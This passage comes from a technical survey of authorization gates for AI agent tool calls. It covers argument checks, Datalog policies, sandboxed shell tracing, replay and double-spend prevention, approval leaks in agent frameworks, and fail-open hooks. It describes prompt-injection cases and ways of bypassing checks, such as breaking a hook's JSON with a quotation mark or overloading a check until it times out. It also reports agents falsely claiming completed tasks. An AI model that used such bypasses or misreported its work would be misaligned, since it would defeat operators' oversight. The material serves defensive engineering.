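The Open Agent Passport puts such conditions in "policy packs", one for each kind of action. Uchibeke's sample pack for refunds requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and specifies the type of each. It also lists the conditions under which the gate denies a refund, such as an amount above the passport's limit.

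Rules that state when to deny, instead of when to allow, go against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The rule "deny if amount > 500" lets through a payment of −430 euros. It also lets through NaN ("not a number"), a value that computers use for undefined results, because every ordering comparison with NaN is false. The rule "allow only if 0 < amount ≤ 500" refuses both. An early prototype of ScopeGate, a gate that Mellafe Zuvic (2026) presents in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, allowed a NaN amount for this reason until testing exposed the error. Uchibeke's sample pack has no lower bound, so it would let a negative refund through. It also doesn't forbid extra fields, which its format language accepts by default. If the payment software recognized an optional field that redirects the money, an attacker could use it without breaking any rule in the pack.

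Even a correct rule fails if the gate and the payment software interpret an argument differently. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| Cause | The call contains | The gate checks | The payment software uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | amount: 43000 | 430 euros, given in cents | 43,000 euros |
| Optional field | amount: 430, no currency | 430 euros | 430 Kuwaiti dinars, over 1,000 euros |
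| Different parsers | amount: "1.250" | 1.25 euros | 1,250 euros |

The units error occurs if a new release of the payment software expects euros where the old one expected cents. Pinning the version prevents this.

In the second row, the software fills in the missing currency from the supplier's record. The GitHub calls failed in the same way. Kim and Kang found that stating "private" created a private repository in both versions. A grant should therefore require every argument that affects the outcome, even if the tool treats it as optional.

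In the third row, the payment software follows the German convention of separating thousands with a point. The gate should require a number instead of text and pass the value it parsed to the payment software.

An exact comparison of recipient names is safer, because a gate that ignores capitalization or trailing spaces may approve a string that the payment software matches to a different recipient. "S-104" is only a reference, which the payment software looks up in the supplier register, so anyone who can edit the register can redirect the payment without changing any argument. The grant can prevent this by naming the bank account.

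### Values from earlier tool results

Sometimes nobody knows the right value when the task begins. A user might ask an agent to pay $100 to whichever company a certain bill names. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, handle this by assigning each argument one of three bindings:

- An attested argument must equal a value from the user's own request or from a trusted record.
- A derived argument must match a specified field in the result of a named earlier tool call from the same session.
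- A free argument can take any value.

For this request, the amount would be attested, and the recipient would be derived from the call that read the bill. If the agent tries to pay someone else because of an unrelated email, the gate denies the payment, even though the tool and amount are correct. It also denies the payment if the agent has not yet read the bill.

A derived binding is only as trustworthy as its source. In call B of the bookkeeping example, the doctored invoice named S-377. If the grant had allowed payment to whichever supplier the invoice named, the gate would have allowed call B. Taking the recipient from the supplier register would stop the fraud, as long as the attacker can't write to it.

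ToolFence uses a language model to choose the bindings for each task. This model sees the user's request and a manifest of tools that the operator has reviewed, but no web pages, emails or third-party descriptions. Injections in that material can't influence the model, though the model may still misunderstand the request. If the task needs a step that the bindings don't cover, a second model can approve an addition. The gate enforces the addition deterministically, but its approval still depends on a model's judgement.

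The manifest also records which tools only read data. ToolFence does not limit how often the agent uses these tools, so a payment tool falsely labeled "read" would escape its limit of one use. To prevent this, Li and colleagues take the labels only from the reviewed manifest.

### Languages for writing the rules

Designers prefer to write these checks in a decidable language, in which every check is certain to end with an answer. A program in an ordinary programming language may never finish, and no general method can predict whether it will. A gate could stop the program after a second and deny the call, but the decision might then depend on how busy the machine was, and a badly written rule could block legitimate payments.

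The Open Agent Passport's language has comparisons and set membership, but no loops, recursion (rules that refer to themselves) or access to outside data. This is enough for the conditions on the example payment, but not for a rule against emailing payroll data outside the company. The agent might copy a salary into a note, summarize the note in a report and then email the report. To catch this, the gate has to follow a chain of steps of unknown length.

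Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use a language that can. Their system, originally called PCAS and now FORGE, takes rules in Datalog, a language first developed for querying databases. The payroll rule could look like this, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Secret(x) :- PayrollFile(x).
Secret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).
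Deny(x)   :- ExternalEmail(x), Secret(x).
```

The second line applies to its own results, so it carries the "secret" label from the payroll file to the note, the report and the email, through any number of steps. Datalog remains decidable because the number of possible facts is finite and rules can only add facts, so evaluation eventually stops. Rules can also test for the absence of a fact, such as a missing approval, as long as no fact depends on its own absence. This restriction ensures that a given set of facts always produces exactly one answer.

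The additional power requires FORGE to record every message, tool call and result, and what each depends on. FORGE treats a model's output as depending on everything in the conversation the model received, which can cause unnecessary denials. If the record misses a dependency, the rules can't take it into account. When no rule either allows or denies an action, FORGE applies a default that the operator chooses, so the operator of a fail-closed gate has to set it to deny.

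FORGE also lets rules call outside functions, including classifiers. Datalog's guarantees do not cover these functions. An outside function can hang, and a classifier may return different results for the same input.

Simple rules are also easier to check in advance. Software can search Datalog rules for contradictions, but Palumbo and colleagues note that the search may miss some when the rules are recursive. Simple rules also help a gate compare delegated grants. For a single payment, the passport's kind of rule is probably the better choice. Datalog's added complexity is justified when permission depends on where information came from.

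### What common toolkits check

In 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for payments. All three let developers control which tools an agent can use, but none checked by default whether a call's argument values were authorized.

LangChain and LlamaIndex find the tool the model named and run it with the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit lets the developer restrict the types of action and the account key's permissions. Within those restrictions, it passes on the amount and customer the model supplied.

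Developers can add their own checks, but they have to put them where they can block a call. LangChain's callbacks are functions that it runs at set moments, such as the start of a tool call. Mellafe Zuvic points out that a callback's return value can't veto the call. Uchibeke lists such a callback as the point where the Open Agent Passport connects to LangChain, so the Passport needs another way to stop a call, such as raising an error that LangChain does not suppress.

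To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed the call on a simulated payment system, but ScopeGate denied it because the attacker's account was not on the operator's list. The audit covers only default settings in public code, and Stripe's servers may make further checks.

ScopeGate allows a call only if the operator has listed the tool, the restricted arguments have permitted values, and any payment is a finite amount between zero and a ceiling. The ceiling applies to each payment, not to the total. Mellafe Zuvic tested the gate with 48 handwritten attacks, including look-alike letters, invisible spaces and values of the wrong type, and the corrected version stopped them all. A model that received the reason for each denial then made 29 unauthorized attempts in 40 rounds, and all of them failed.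 In a separate test, the gate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These are small tests by the gate's own developer. They also can't show whether an operator has restricted the right arguments, and ScopeGate accepts any value for an argument the operator left out of the policy.

### Shell commands

All these checks assume that the arguments describe what the tool will do. A shell tool's only argument is a line of text that the computer runs as a command. The text "python close_month.py" shows almost nothing about what the command will do, because that depends on a script that the agent may have written a minute earlier.

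Even a command that seems clear can have different effects when it is run again. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a harmless status report to GitHub, then copies the company's confidential inventory into the report file and runs the same upload command again. A gate should allow the first upload and deny the second, but it can't tell them apart by the command's text.

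Tether therefore runs the command before deciding whether to keep its effects. It uses a temporary layer over the file system, so the real files stay unchanged, and holds outgoing network requests. Meanwhile it records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or use the network. Tether translates these into simpler actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows them, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the network requests; otherwise it discards both. But it has to decide on each network request while the command is still running, and it can't take back a request it has already forwarded.

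System calls show which files a program opened, but not how it used their contents. If a script reads payroll.csv and then writes summary.txt, Tether treats the summary as containing payroll data, even if the script wrote only the date. This over-approximation, treating every data flow that could have happened as if it did, makes missed leaks less likely but causes some false alarms. For instance, a search through every file on the disk also opens the secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read them and blocks some of its later actions.

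In tests on recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs in which it could trace every action. It also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 17 of these, the agent read sensitive files, for example through a broad search. In another 50, the agent edited protected files without being asked to, which a company might well want to block.

Over-approximation protects only against data flows that the tracing can detect. Programs can move data in many ways, so Sistla and colleagues generated file operations with known data flows, carried them out by randomly chosen methods, and compared Tether's results with the correct ones. They also had a model attack the system. The model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed gaps, such as a failure to track hard links, which give a file a second name. Tether's machine-checked proofs don't cover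 such gaps, because the proofs start from the translated actions.

Tether can't follow data through background processes or databases, so a strict policy has to block them entirely. It also can't recognize a harmful edit to a file the agent is allowed to change, because a malicious line of code and a useful one produce the same system calls.

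## Making sure the approved call runs, and runs once

Even if the gate allows call A, the payment of 430 euros to S-104, the company can still lose money if the payment software executes a different transfer, executes this one twice, or sends it before the gate returns its decision. Preventing these failures depends on the steps between the gate's decision and the bank.

### The gap between check and use

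Software has a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw when it checks something and then acts on it after it may have changed. Agents are prone to this because a model can take seconds between reading a fact and acting on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes three remedies: rewriting the user's prompt, watching for risky pairs of tool calls, and fusing such a pair into one tool so the model has no turn between the two calls. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the three together reduced the rate of these flaws only from 12% to 8%. Fusing works for the pairs it covers, but a language model picks the pairs and may miss some.

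A gate can rule out changes to an approved call by comparing it with the call about to run. *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026), a draft specification for internet standards, describes how to do this. When the model proposes a call, the software computes a digest, a hash of the arguments in canonical form. A validation service checks the call and signs a short-lived authority that covers the digest, the tool, the destination and the component that may run the call. Just before running the tool, that component hashes the arguments it now holds and denies the call if the digests differ. An authority for a refund of 12.00 therefore can't be used for one of 1,200.00. Das places this check in the component that runs the tool because an earlier check would miss any later change.

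The printed procedure hashes the canonical form of the arguments but passes the original arguments to the tool, which leaves a small gap. If the originals are still text, the gate and the tool may parse a repeated field differently, as with grants. It is safer to serialize the values that the gate checked and send the tool exactly those bytes.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) is a policy language with its own monitor. The agent refers to stored values by name, and the monitor looks them up and derives the call's arguments from them. Nobody can change a value once it is stored. A reviewer can approve one exact call, and the approval stops matching if the agent edits the approved text. The agent needs a new approval even if it regenerates identical text, which is strict but leaves no doubt about what the reviewer saw.

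Even if an approved call stays the same, its surroundings can change before it runs. A software patch that is harmless in one version of a program may break another. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore binds each approval to an "action manifest", which records the call, the system state that the check relied on, the policy version, the user and the revision of the tool's adapter. If any of these changes, the manifest's digest changes too, and the gate blocks the call. The gate can't detect changes in anything the manifest doesn't record, such as the balance of the company's account.

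### Spending a use before the call runs

A digest does not stop an approved call from being repeated, because an exact copy has the same digest. The usual defence is a nonce, a random number that is valid once. The gate stores every nonce it accepts and denies any call that reuses one. It can delete a nonce when the authority expires, which in Das's sample happens after nine seconds.

The bookkeeping grant's single-use limit works the same way, with the grant's identifier in place of the nonce. But suppose two copies of call A arrive at almost the same moment. The gate looks up the grant for the first copy and finds no earlier use. Before recording anything, it looks up the grant for the second copy and finds the same, so both payments go through.

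To prevent this, the gate has to check and record the use in one indivisible step. The checker in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) has a single operation for this:

check_and_consume(e, lease, proofs, σ) → allow(σ′) | deny

Here e is the proposed effect, the lease is the grant, and σ is the record of what the agent has already used. The operation returns either a denial or an approval together with the updated record σ′, so no other call can read the state in between. An ordinary database can do the equivalent with an update that changes the remaining uses from 1 to 0 only if they are still 1. The gate allows the call only if the update changed that number.

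If several gates accept the same grants, they must share this record, or an agent could use a single-use grant once at each gate. Santos-Grueiro uses a linearizable ledger, which answers simultaneous requests as if they had arrived one after another. In ten fault tests with 29 attempts to use an authorization, the ledger never admitted the same action twice.

Das's procedure goes further and puts the tool's execution in the same indivisible step as spending the grant. This can work for a change to the company's own database, but not for a bank transfer, because the company's software can't undo the bank's part if something fails halfway. The gate therefore has to record the grant's use either before or after the tool runs. If it records the use after the tool returns, a crash in between leaves a grant that looks unused although the money has gone. Recording the use first is safer for payments,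 though a crash may then leave a spent grant and no payment.

Agenra charges a call's quota before running the tool. A call can have several effects, such as an email to two recipients, and each effect needs one unit of quota from the user's permissions and one from a separate list set by the application. For each effect, the monitor goes through each list in order and tentatively reserves a unit from the first matching permission that has any left. If either list can't cover every effect, the monitor discards all the reservations and denies the call. Otherwise it makes the charges permanent and then runs the tool. It waits for each call's result before starting the next, which rules out the race between two copies but prevents the agent from running calls in parallel.

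Agenra gives no refund when a tool fails, because a call that returns an error may still have taken effect. A mail server, for example, may deliver a message and then drop the connection. If the monitor refunded the unit, the agent could send the message again, and an attacker who could trigger such errors could make it do so many times. Shivakumar and colleagues contrast this with Dyad, an open-source app builder that gives users their quota back when a message to its agent fails. That is reasonable for Dyad, where a wrong refund gives the user one extra free message. For payments, the stricter rule is justified, even though a transfer that really did fail needs a new grant.

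Permanent charges can also block legitimate work. Suppose one single-use permission covers S-104 or S-118, another covers S-104 or S-130, and the agent first pays S-104. Charging the first permission leaves the agent unable to pay S-118, and charging the second leaves it unable to pay S-130. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can always choose correctly without knowing the later calls. An agent that knows its plan could avoid the problem by naming the permission to charge.

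### A payment that times out

At 09:05:00 the gate consumes the single-use grant, and the payment software sends the transfer. After 30 seconds without a reply, the software reports a timeout. The company can't tell from the timeout whether the bank never received the request, the bank paid but the confirmation was lost, or the request is still in a queue and could lead to a payment in ten minutes.

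If the agent repeats the call, the gate denies it. This prevents a second payment but may leave the invoice unpaid. If the accounts service then signs a new grant to get the invoice paid, the company may pay twice.

Checking the account before retrying works if the confirmation got lost. But Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that it can't work in general while a request may still be on its way. Suppose the account statement lags by two minutes, and the agent follows a procedure that always gets the invoice paid within five minutes if the bank never received the first request. If the first request is only delayed and the bank executes it eight minutes after the timeout, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen until then if the request had vanished. It therefore pays again, and the bank later executes the first payment too. Waiting helps only if the bank guarantees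 a maximum delay, because the agent can then wait for that time plus the statement's lag before it checks.

An idempotency key solves the problem without waiting. It is a label that the sender attaches to a request. The bank carries out at most one request with each label and answers any repeat with the original result.

| What happened to the first request | Retry without a key | Retry with the same key |
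|---|---|---|
| It never reached the bank | One payment | One payment |
| The bank paid, but the confirmation got lost | Two payments | One payment |
| It is still on its way | Two payments | One payment, whichever request arrives first |

A key also helps when the network delivers one request twice. The sender gets no error in that case, so the agent could not prevent the second payment by checking.

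Li measured how much this matters with LIMBO, a set of six simulated services that deliberately produce such faults. Li told six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to perform every action exactly once. They almost always checked before retrying. After a lost confirmation, they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered it twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, by Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), calls the risk that remains with checking alone a "small window". Li's figures suggest that the window is large when a request is late, though they don't show how often that happens with real services.

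In a further test with four models, Li let every service accept keys, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. When services lacked keys, software that retried automatically caused more duplicates, because it repeated requests before the model had any sign of a failure. Agents also rarely detected their mistakes, and they reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

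These results are a good reason for the gate to create the key rather than leave it to the model. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key as a hash of the agent, the action, its content and a time interval. But a retry that falls into the next interval gets a new key, and two genuine payments of the same amount to the same supplier get the same key if they fall within one interval. The bookkeeping gate can make a better key from the grant. A key made from "G-7731, use 1" stays the same for every retry and differs for every payment that the accounts service authorizes separately.

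After a timeout, the payment software can then resend the stored request with the same key. The gate doesn't need to count this as another use, because the bank will treat both requests as one payment. If the bank doesn't accept keys, the gate should keep denying repeats and pass the case to a person as "outcome unknown". Santos-Grueiro likewise doesn't promise that an outside service acts exactly once, because that depends on the service recognizing duplicates.

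### Calls that run while another awaits approval

Many companies want a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, so the software frameworks for building agents let developers pause a run for approval, cancel it or limit its time. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tests whether anything happens after such a stop. The important moment is the commit point, after which a tool can no longer take back an effect. The paper states four clauses that users would expect to hold and tests them in LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests use small fixed programs without a language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks.

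| Clause | Frameworks that broke it |
|---|---|
| Approval: no gated effect happens between the pause and the decision | All five that can ask for approval before an action |
| Rejection: a rejected effect never happens | The same five |
| Resumption: each effect happens at most once | LangGraph and LangGraph.js, out of five tested |
| Cancellation and timeout: no effect happens after the caller has seen the stop | All six, in at least one way of cancelling |

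CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so the first two clauses don't apply to it. LangGraph violated the resumption clause because it restarts an interrupted step from the beginning and repeats whatever the step did before the pause. Most of the cancellation failures happened because tools ran in a separate thread and continued after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

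The approval failure arises when an agent makes several calls at once. Suppose the bookkeeping agent proposes a payment to S-104 and, in the same response, an email telling the supplier that the money is on its way. The framework pauses the payment for a manager's approval but still sends the email. If the manager says no, the supplier has already received a false promise. The framework finishes the parallel call before it returns control to anyone who could answer, so a faster decision from the manager wouldn't help.

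Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 effects in the same step as the approval request happened during the pause. None of the 363 effects later in the request's own branch did, nor did any of the 331 that LangGraph had scheduled for later steps in other branches. So the framework reliably holds back effects that depend on the approval, and fails only for those that run in the same step as the request.

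To test whether real models trigger this, Khan ran four of them on three LangGraph tasks, with 100 runs per model on each task. The approval request was on one branch and the consequential action on another. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the action took effect during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none. The action took effect whenever a model put the calls into one response.

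Newer models have since replaced all four, and Khan chose the tasks because they tend to produce parallel calls. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the models mostly made their changes one at a time. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. The risk depends heavily on the task, so developers can't rely on a model to make changes one at a time.

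Khan's proposition explains what a framework can do about it. It assumes that branches of one step can run at the same time, and that a request for approval pauses only its own branch. If a step contains such a request and a parallel action with an effect, at least one of three things must be true:

- The framework serializes, so the parallel action waits until someone has decided.
- The effect leaks, which means that it happens during the pause.
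- A component outside the step's schedule admits each effect, and holds back those that still need a decision.

The proof has three cases. If nothing delays the parallel effect until the decision, the effect leaks. If the step's own schedule delays it, effects no longer run in parallel. Any other source of delay is by definition a component outside the schedule. The proposition doesn't require that component to be outside the framework, but Khan puts it there so that one repair works for every framework and keeps working when they are updated.

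SoundGate, Khan's version of this component, is a separate program that every tool calls for permission just before acting. Each request specifies the run, a key for the effect, and whether a person must approve the effect. SoundGate refuses the request if someone has cancelled the run, or if the effect has already been released or rejected by a person. If the effect needs approval, SoundGate holds it. Otherwise, SoundGate records the effect as released, then lets the tool act. Agenra also counts an effect as used before the tool runs. A hold stops only that effect, so the agent can keep reading files or preparing other work.

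With SoundGate, none of the 1,200 runs leaked. It also blocked every failure that the fixed programs had produced in the six frameworks. In 20 runs on τ-bench with automatic approval, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each. These results depend on every tool querying SoundGate before it acts. Khan uses the operating system to enforce this for network traffic. Khan also checked the core logic with several verification tools.

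SoundGate doesn't check grants or arguments, so it complements the gate in the bookkeeping example. An approval covers only the run and the key. If the key is "pay invoice 2291", the manager's approval doesn't fix the amount, so a tool could still send a different one. Including a digest of the arguments in the key prevents this.

### Letting the agent continue while an effect waits

An agent often can't do much while one of its actions is on hold, because the next step builds on the result. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor of the same name, built around a virtual machine. It lets the agent continue as if the action had happened, and decides whether to allow the effect only when it is about to become irreversible. By then, the monitor also has more evidence.

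In their example, a coding agent reads an online guide with instructions to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many projects use harmless hooks, so refusing them all would obstruct normal work. Kairos writes the hook to a temporary copy of the files that only the agent can see. The agent keeps working, and when it saves its code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. Kairos refuses that request under its policy and uses it as evidence to discard the hook too.

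How Kairos holds an effect depends on its type:

- It stages file changes in the temporary copy and later applies or discards them.
- It stalls a request whose answer the agent doesn't need, and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
- It blocks a request whose answer the agent does need until it has decided.

A bank transfer could fall into either of the last two groups. If the agent only needs to know that the bank accepted the transfer, a stand-in reply is enough, and the agent can mark the invoice as paid in the temporary files. If it needs the bank's reference number, it has to wait. It also has to wait if it wants to email the supplier about the payment, because Kairos must settle the transfer before anything based on a stand-in reply leaves the machine.

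Fixed rules release or refuse the clear cases, and a second language model decides the rest. This model can't overrule a refusal by the rules, but an attacker may still persuade it to release something the rules left open. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with the older GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of its tasks when no attack was present, about as many as without any defence. A strict version that refused every unclear case stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks, so the benefit of holding effects was that the agent could complete more tasks.

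Holding effects also has drawbacks. If Kairos refuses an effect, it can restore the files but can't erase the agent's memory of a stand-in reply, so it has to tell the agent that the action never happened. The current version can keep only one group of held effects open at a time. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

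Holding a call for a person's approval or for more evidence also lengthens the time between check and use. If call A arrives at 09:14 and the manager approves it at 09:20, the grant has already expired. The gate should therefore reserve the grant's use when the hold begins, so that no other call can take it, and check again for expiry or withdrawal before it releases the payment. If the manager rejects the payment, the gate can safely return the reserved use because the bank never received the request, whereas after a timeout the bank may have received it.

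## What happens when a check cannot be completed

The checks described so far either pass or fail. A gate also receives calls it can't check, because the call is damaged or something the gate depends on has stopped working. A gate that denies calls only when it finds a violation may let these through. The table gives examples from the bookkeeping agent.

| Case | Example | How a careless gate could allow the call |
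|---|---|---|
| Malformed input | The text of the call breaks off halfway | The parser fills the gaps with default values |
| Missing field | The call names no recipient | The gate skips the recipient check |
| Unknown tool | The model asks for payments.send | No rule mentions the tool, so no rule denies it |
| Unreachable policy service | The list of withdrawn grants doesn't load | The gate treats the list as empty |
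| Exception (an error that interrupts the program) | The amount is text, and comparing it with 500 raises an error | Other code catches the error and carries on |
| Timeout | The record of used grants doesn't answer | The payment software stops waiting and sends the transfer |
| Unreadable clock | The clock returns zero | Zero is earlier than any expiry time |

### A single path to allow

A fail-closed gate has one line that returns allow, and the program reaches it only after every check has succeeded:

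```
function decide(call_text):
    try, for at most 500 ms:
        call  = parse_strictly(call_text)
        now   = read_clock()
        grant = find_grant(call)
        if  issuer_and_signature_ok(grant) is true
        and in_force(grant, now) is true
        and matches(call, grant) is true
        and consume_one_use(grant) is true:
            return ALLOW
    catch any error or timeout:
        log_if_possible(error)
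    return DENY
```

Here "is true" means the exact value true. Under a looser test in Python, for example, any non-empty text counts as true, so a check that returned the message "service unavailable" would pass. The time limit makes the answer depend on how busy the machine is, but this is safe because a timeout can only turn an allow into a deny. If a timeout occurs just after the gate has consumed the grant's use, the grant is used up and no payment is made, as with a crash at that point.

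The payment software needs the same structure. It should run the tool only if it receives ALLOW. If it runs the tool unless it receives DENY, the payment will go through when the gate crashes and returns nothing.

Uchibeke's algorithm for the Open Agent Passport also has only one line that returns allow, but that line comes last and applies to any call the earlier lines haven't denied. As printed, the algorithm denies a call when a rule's condition is true. If an error made the evaluation return nothing, the algorithm would skip that rule and could allow the call. The company's software does deny such calls. In a public contest to trick a payment agent, it denied 173 calls with missing fields or wrong types, about 7% of all its denials.

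### A framework that swallows the denial

A correct gate can still fail if the software around it discards its answer. Because a LangChain callback's return value can't veto a call, a gate that runs as a callback has to raise an exception. LangChain's source code, in version 0.3, handles callbacks roughly like this:

```
for callback in callbacks:
    try:
        callback(call)           # the gate raises "denied" here
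    catch error:
        log_warning(error)
        if callback.raise_error: raise error
run_tool(call)
```

LangChain's `raise_error` setting is off by default, according to its reference documentation, so the framework logs a callback's denial as a warning and runs the tool. This default is sensible for callbacks that collect statistics, because a bug in such a callback shouldn't stop the agent.

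Turning the setting on doesn't help if the gate is an asynchronous function (one that can pause while other work continues) and the agent runs synchronously. In that case, LangChain runs the function separately and logs any exception without passing it on.

### Three defects in Raucle

EPIC28's *Why Raucle's gate actually holds* (2026) describes three fail-open defects that the company found when it reviewed Raucle, its own gate for agents.

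Raucle's LangChain callback detected a forbidden call and raised an exception, but LangChain logged the exception and ran the tool anyway. The agent never saw the denial. The company then turned on `raise_error` and a second setting that keeps the callback in the main sequence of execution. It also added code comments to both settings, because a programmer who removed either one would get no warning that the gate had stopped working.

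Another defect was that Raucle's MCP server allowed calls with missing arguments. The server scanned each call's arguments for policy violations, but when a required argument was missing, the scanner received an empty string and found nothing wrong with it. In the bookkeeping example, a scanner that searches for forbidden recipients would approve a payment with no recipient, and the payment software might then fill in a default. Raucle now denies incomplete calls before applying any policy.

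The remaining defect was in the expiry check. Raucle compared the times correctly, but only when it created the grant, and it used the issuing machine's clock, so a long session could keep using a grant after it had expired. Raucle now checks expiry at every call against the gate's own clock.

This is the company's own account, and EPIC28 also sells reviews of this kind. LangChain's source code confirms that the framework ignores denials by default. EPIC28 calls fail-open behaviour the most common structural defect in security tools for agents but gives no counts to support this. It also doesn't report whether anyone exploited the defects in Raucle.

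### How agent products treat a failed hook

Developers can attach a gate to many agents as a hook, which is a script or web service that the product calls at a set moment, such as just before a tool call. A script returns a number, called an exit code, when it ends. In Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, 0 means that the script ran normally and 2 means deny. These products generally treat any other number as a fault in the hook and let the call go ahead. That includes 1, the usual code for failure on Unix systems, so a script that correctly spots a forbidden payment and exits with 1 doesn't stop the payment. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Hook Gotchas*, a practitioner's guide to Codex, that this design is based on the assumption that users would rather have a working agent with a broken hook than an agent that is stuck.

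The table summarizes the vendors' documentation for Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot, Mistral AI's Vibe and a preview feature of Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and the defaults in Cursor's *Hooks*.

| Product | The hook crashes or returns an error | The hook times out | How to make it deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Call proceeds | Call proceeds | Set onFailure to "block" |
| GitHub Copilot, script | Deny | Call proceeds | Crashes already deny; timeouts never do |
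| GitHub Copilot, web service | Call proceeds | Call proceeds | Use a script, which covers crashes only |
| Cursor | Call proceeds | Call proceeds | Set failClosed to true |
| Mistral Vibe | Call proceeds with a warning | Call proceeds with a warning | Set strict to true |
| Copilot Studio | Call proceeds | Call proceeds after one second | Choose "Block the query" |

In Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, a call that proceeds without a completed check still goes through the product's normal permission process, which may ask the user. But Copilot's cloud agent runs with every tool approved in advance, so nobody is asked. Administrators can install hooks on Copilot's command-line version to enforce company policy, but even these fail open on a timeout. An attacker who can slow a check down, for example by overloading the service behind it, can therefore bypass it. In Copilot Studio, if the checker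 doesn't respond within a second, the agent "assumes approval", in Microsoft's words.

A hook can also fail by returning an answer that the product doesn't support. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Hooks* lists "ask" among the answers that Codex can read but doesn't yet support. If a hook returns it to request a person's approval, Codex reports an error and continues the call. GitHub's cloud agent treats the same answer as a denial, because no user is there to ask.

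A user's bug report on Cursor's forum, *beforeShellExecution hook*, describes a hook that tried to block uploads of code. The hook pasted the command's text into its response, the response was not valid JSON, and Cursor ran the command. A quotation mark in a command is enough to break JSON built this way, so an agent could get around the block by adding one. The forum reply acknowledged that failing open is the wrong default for security hooks.

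These defaults suit hooks that tidy code or collect statistics. They are wrong for a gate, so a developer building one has to find and change the setting in each product.

### The costs of refusing

A fail-closed gate blocks every call it can't check, so the agent stops work when a service the gate depends on is down. Suppose the gate needs the policy service, the list of withdrawn grants and the record of used grants, and each is available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are available 0.999³ ≈ 99.7% of the time, so the agent is idle for about 26 hours a year, compared with about nine if the gate needed only one of them. After an hour-long outage, every fifteen-minute grant that was waiting has expired, and the accounts service has to sign them all again. An attacker who can overload the gate can stop the company from making any payments, although this doesn't let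 them steal money.

A refusal halfway through a task can be worse than one at the start. Suppose the agent is moving the company's rent payments to another bank. It cancels the old standing order, the policy service goes down, and the gate denies the new one, so the landlord isn't paid. If the agent did the steps in the opposite order, it could pay the rent twice. The gate can reduce the risk by checking and reserving the grants for both steps before it allows either. That prevents a refusal on policy grounds, but an outage between the steps can still cause one.

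Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, measured how stricter rules affect task completion. They replayed scripted sequences of tool calls in 225 runs, turned a fifth of the eligible calls into misuse, and made some tools fail. With no rules, the system blocked none of the unsafe actions and completed 35.6% of the tasks. Checking the format of calls and restricting the list of tools changed neither figure. Limits on arguments and on the number of calls raised the share of unsafe actions blocked to 59.7% and cut completed tasks to 13.3%. Adding human approvals changed these figures to 68.1% and 6.7%. The drop in completed tasks would probably be smaller for a real agent, which, unlike a script, can look for another route after a denial. The strictest rules wrongly blocked only 6.7% of harmless calls, but one such block can be enough to make a task with many steps fail.

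Blocking a tool call is always safe only if the policy forbids actions and never requires one. A security agent may have to disconnect a hacked computer within minutes, and a finance agent may have to cancel a fraudulent transfer before the bank sends it. If the hackers can also disable the monitor, a fail-closed design will stop the security agent from disconnecting the computer. Builders face the same problem with electric locks, because a vault should stay locked in a power cut but a fire exit should open.

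Refusals can also reveal information to the agent, such as the existence of a protected record, as Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, points out.

### Keeping work going during an outage

The gate can depend less on other services if it keeps local copies of the policy and the list of withdrawn grants. Each copy should carry a signed creation time, and the gate should use it only while

now − creation time ≤ maximum age

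With a maximum age of five minutes, a copy made at 09:02 works until 09:07. If the company withdraws grant G-7731 at 09:04 and the network fails before the update reaches the gate, the grant stays usable for up to three more minutes. A longer maximum age lets tool calls continue through a longer outage but increases the risk that a withdrawn grant will be used. The company could allow an hour for tools that only read public data and two minutes for payments.

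The Open Agent Passport can evaluate its rules on the agent's own machine. In Uchibeke's measurements, this took a median of 174 milliseconds, compared with 53 milliseconds for the cloud service, because a separate Python process had to start for each decision.

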